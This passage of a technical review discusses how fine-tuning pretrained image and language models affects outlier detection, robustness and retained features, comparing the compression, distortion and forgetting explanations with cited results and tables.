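All these experiments measure how accurately a model labels known classes, not how well it detects outliers. Chen and colleagues tested detection directly, and LP-FT was their best method for limiting the damage to RoBERTa. It restored part of the model's ability to detect texts from other sources but made unseen classes harder to detect. Smaller feature changes would explain both results, because they preserve general features but separate the task's classes less.

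Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, ran a similar comparison on images. Their seven outlier sets included noise, textures, scenes and house numbers. They also scored how similar each network's representation was to the pretrained one, with 1 meaning identical up to rotation and overall scale.

| Task | AUROC, linear probing | AUROC, fine-tuning | AUROC, LP-FT | Similarity, fine-tuning | Similarity, LP-FT |
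|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.1% | 100.0% | 65.1% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Sketches | 86.8% | 88.4% | 90.2% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Animals | 99.1% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 0.78 | 0.99 |

LP-FT did slightly better than full fine-tuning on sketches and animals, but full fine-tuning did far better on CIFAR-10, even though it changed the representation more. The detection score may explain much of the CIFAR-10 gap, as it did when Miyai and colleagues tested the same kind of frozen network on that dataset.

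*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with LP-FT, which fits the output layer before fine-tuning the whole model, improved both accuracy and outlier detection. Several other methods, including WiSE-FT, also improved both, so the benefit was not specific to fitting the output layer first.

### Larger pretraining datasets and larger losses

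Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), later revised as *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, uses the term for a pretrained model's loss of knowledge during fine-tuning. It measures this loss by how far accuracy falls on ImageNet, which all the models had learned before the experiment. This definition does not specify what causes the loss.

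Their benchmark consists of eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, artistic renditions, difficult photographs and images with added noise or blur. They fine-tune a model on one variant for 10 epochs and test it on the other seven. If $A^{(j)}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the model's original accuracy on variant $j$ and $A^{(j)}_i$ its accuracy after fine-tuning on variant $i$, the change in robustness is

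$$RI_i=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\ne i}\left(A^{(j)}_i-A^{(j)}_{\mathrm{pre}}\right).$$

They repeat this for all eight variants and average the results. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining data usually meant higher accuracy. A Vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet-1k averaged 41.8%. The model first pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million images averaged 60.6%, and the one first pretrained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion images, averaged 60.4%.

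After fine-tuning, robustness was worst in the models with the largest and most diverse pretraining data. Hwang and colleagues report an average loss of 38.1 points with large-scale pretraining. This reduces accuracy from about 60% to roughly 22%, well below the ImageNet-1k model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Higher starting accuracy therefore can't fully explain the result. The finding applies mainly to fine-tuning on small datasets, and it doesn't mean that large-scale pretraining is harmful in itself. For the LAION-2B models, linear probing preserved robustness best.

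Kumar and colleagues' theory doesn't readily explain these losses. In that theory, the damage comes from a random or zero output layer, but these models kept the output layer they had already trained on ImageNet. LP-FT also reduced the average loss only slightly, from 38.1 to 37.1 points. Forgetting fits the losses better, since ImageNet accuracy generally fell more when the fine-tuning dataset was less similar to ImageNet. But that similarity did not consistently predict accuracy on the other variants.

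*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models. Longer pretraining made them more sensitive to later weight changes, so extra pretraining could eventually make the fine-tuned model worse. The paper proves that this happens in a two-layer linear network unless regularisation limits the weight changes. That regularisation can also prevent the network from learning the new task well.

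### Lost or hidden information

A network can become less accurate on a task without losing information about it, because its output layer may no longer suit its features. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) therefore fits a new linear classifier to the changed features, using data from the original task, and counts only the accuracy that this classifier fails to recover as forgetting.

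In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on sketches or artistic renditions of half their classes. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the other half from 23.8% to 3.5%. But it raised accuracy on those classes from 32.5% to 50.5% when the researchers ignored the output layer and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average representation.

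The features had improved, but fine-tuning had made the absent classes' logits too low compared with those of the other classes. Mai and colleagues added the same constant to all the absent classes' logits, which raised accuracy on those classes to 30.5% or 54.0%, depending on how they chose the constant. Neither way of choosing it used images of the absent classes. The result agrees with the finding that fine-tuning often helps detect unseen classes from the same kind of data, but the experiment doesn't test outliers from another domain.

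Some information may be harder to recover. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on a sequence of tasks, such as one half of CIFAR-10's classes and then the other. They tracked individual features from earlier tasks with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a representation using a few active features from a much larger set. Many features that seemed to have vanished reappeared after a linear map converted the new representation back towards the old one. Others did not, and recovery became slightly less successful as the network learned more tasks.

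### Where the explanations differ

Compression, distortion and forgetting can all occur in one network, but they lead to different expectations about how fine-tuning affects detection.

| Test | Compression | Distortion | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long training | Loss can continue after the network has learned the task | Change stops when the training error is near zero | Loss can continue while the weights keep changing |
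| First few steps | Little loss if compression is a late phase, more if it accompanies learning | Large change with a random output layer, little with a fitted one | Large loss if the steps are large, even with a fitted output layer |
| Varied fine-tuning data | Protects features that help predict the label | Leaves fewer directions outside the training span, whatever the labels | Protects more if the data resemble the pretraining data |
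| Newly fitted probe | Recovers little if compression is strong | Recovers most of the signal | Depends on how much training has overwritten |

Several results fit all three explanations. RoBERTa's early decline on newsgroup posts happened while the network was learning quickly and its new output layer was still adapting. Its longer decline on film reviews seems to favour compression or forgetting, but test accuracy can stay flat while the training error is still falling, so distortion could have continued too. The fall in effective rank that Yang and colleagues describe is also ambiguous. In the two-dimensional example, fine-tuning tripled the feature's weight on $x_1$ without shrinking its weight on $x_2$, so a larger share of the feature's response lay in the task's direction.

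The effect of the output layer separates the explanations better. LP-FT preserved part of RoBERTa's ability to detect texts from other sources, but the output layer's starting point wouldn't matter if training always reached a minimal representation. LLaMA also kept this ability when it learned to write the label using its existing word-prediction layer, but its distance-based scores got worse when a new classifier replaced that layer. The labels carry the same information in both cases, so the bottleneck loss doesn't explain the difference. Distortion does, because a new classifier normally starts from random values. Forgetting could also explain it, since writing the label gives the model continued practice at predicting text.

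In Müller and Hein's survey, a higher learning rate made detection worse. This is harder to explain by distortion alone, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies even with infinitely small steps and so gives no reason to expect the rate to matter. A higher rate could cause more forgetting, and it would also strengthen compression through weight decay.

Fine-tuning on varied data has so far done little to distinguish the explanations. Fine-tuning on ImageNet often improves detection, but ImageNet has varied images, has labels that depend on that variety, and closely resembles common pretraining data. Any of these could explain the improvement. A more informative test would vary the images in ways unrelated to the labels, for example by training a tissue classifier on slides with many different stains. Distortion predicts that this would protect the network's response to stain, whereas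 compression predicts that the network would learn to ignore stain.

Probes give mixed results. Chen and colleagues' probes for sentence length and word order became less accurate, which fits compression or forgetting better than a simple mismatch between the features and the output layer. But on colon tissue, fine-tuned DINOv2 kept most of the signal that separates slides from outliers, which counts against strong compression.
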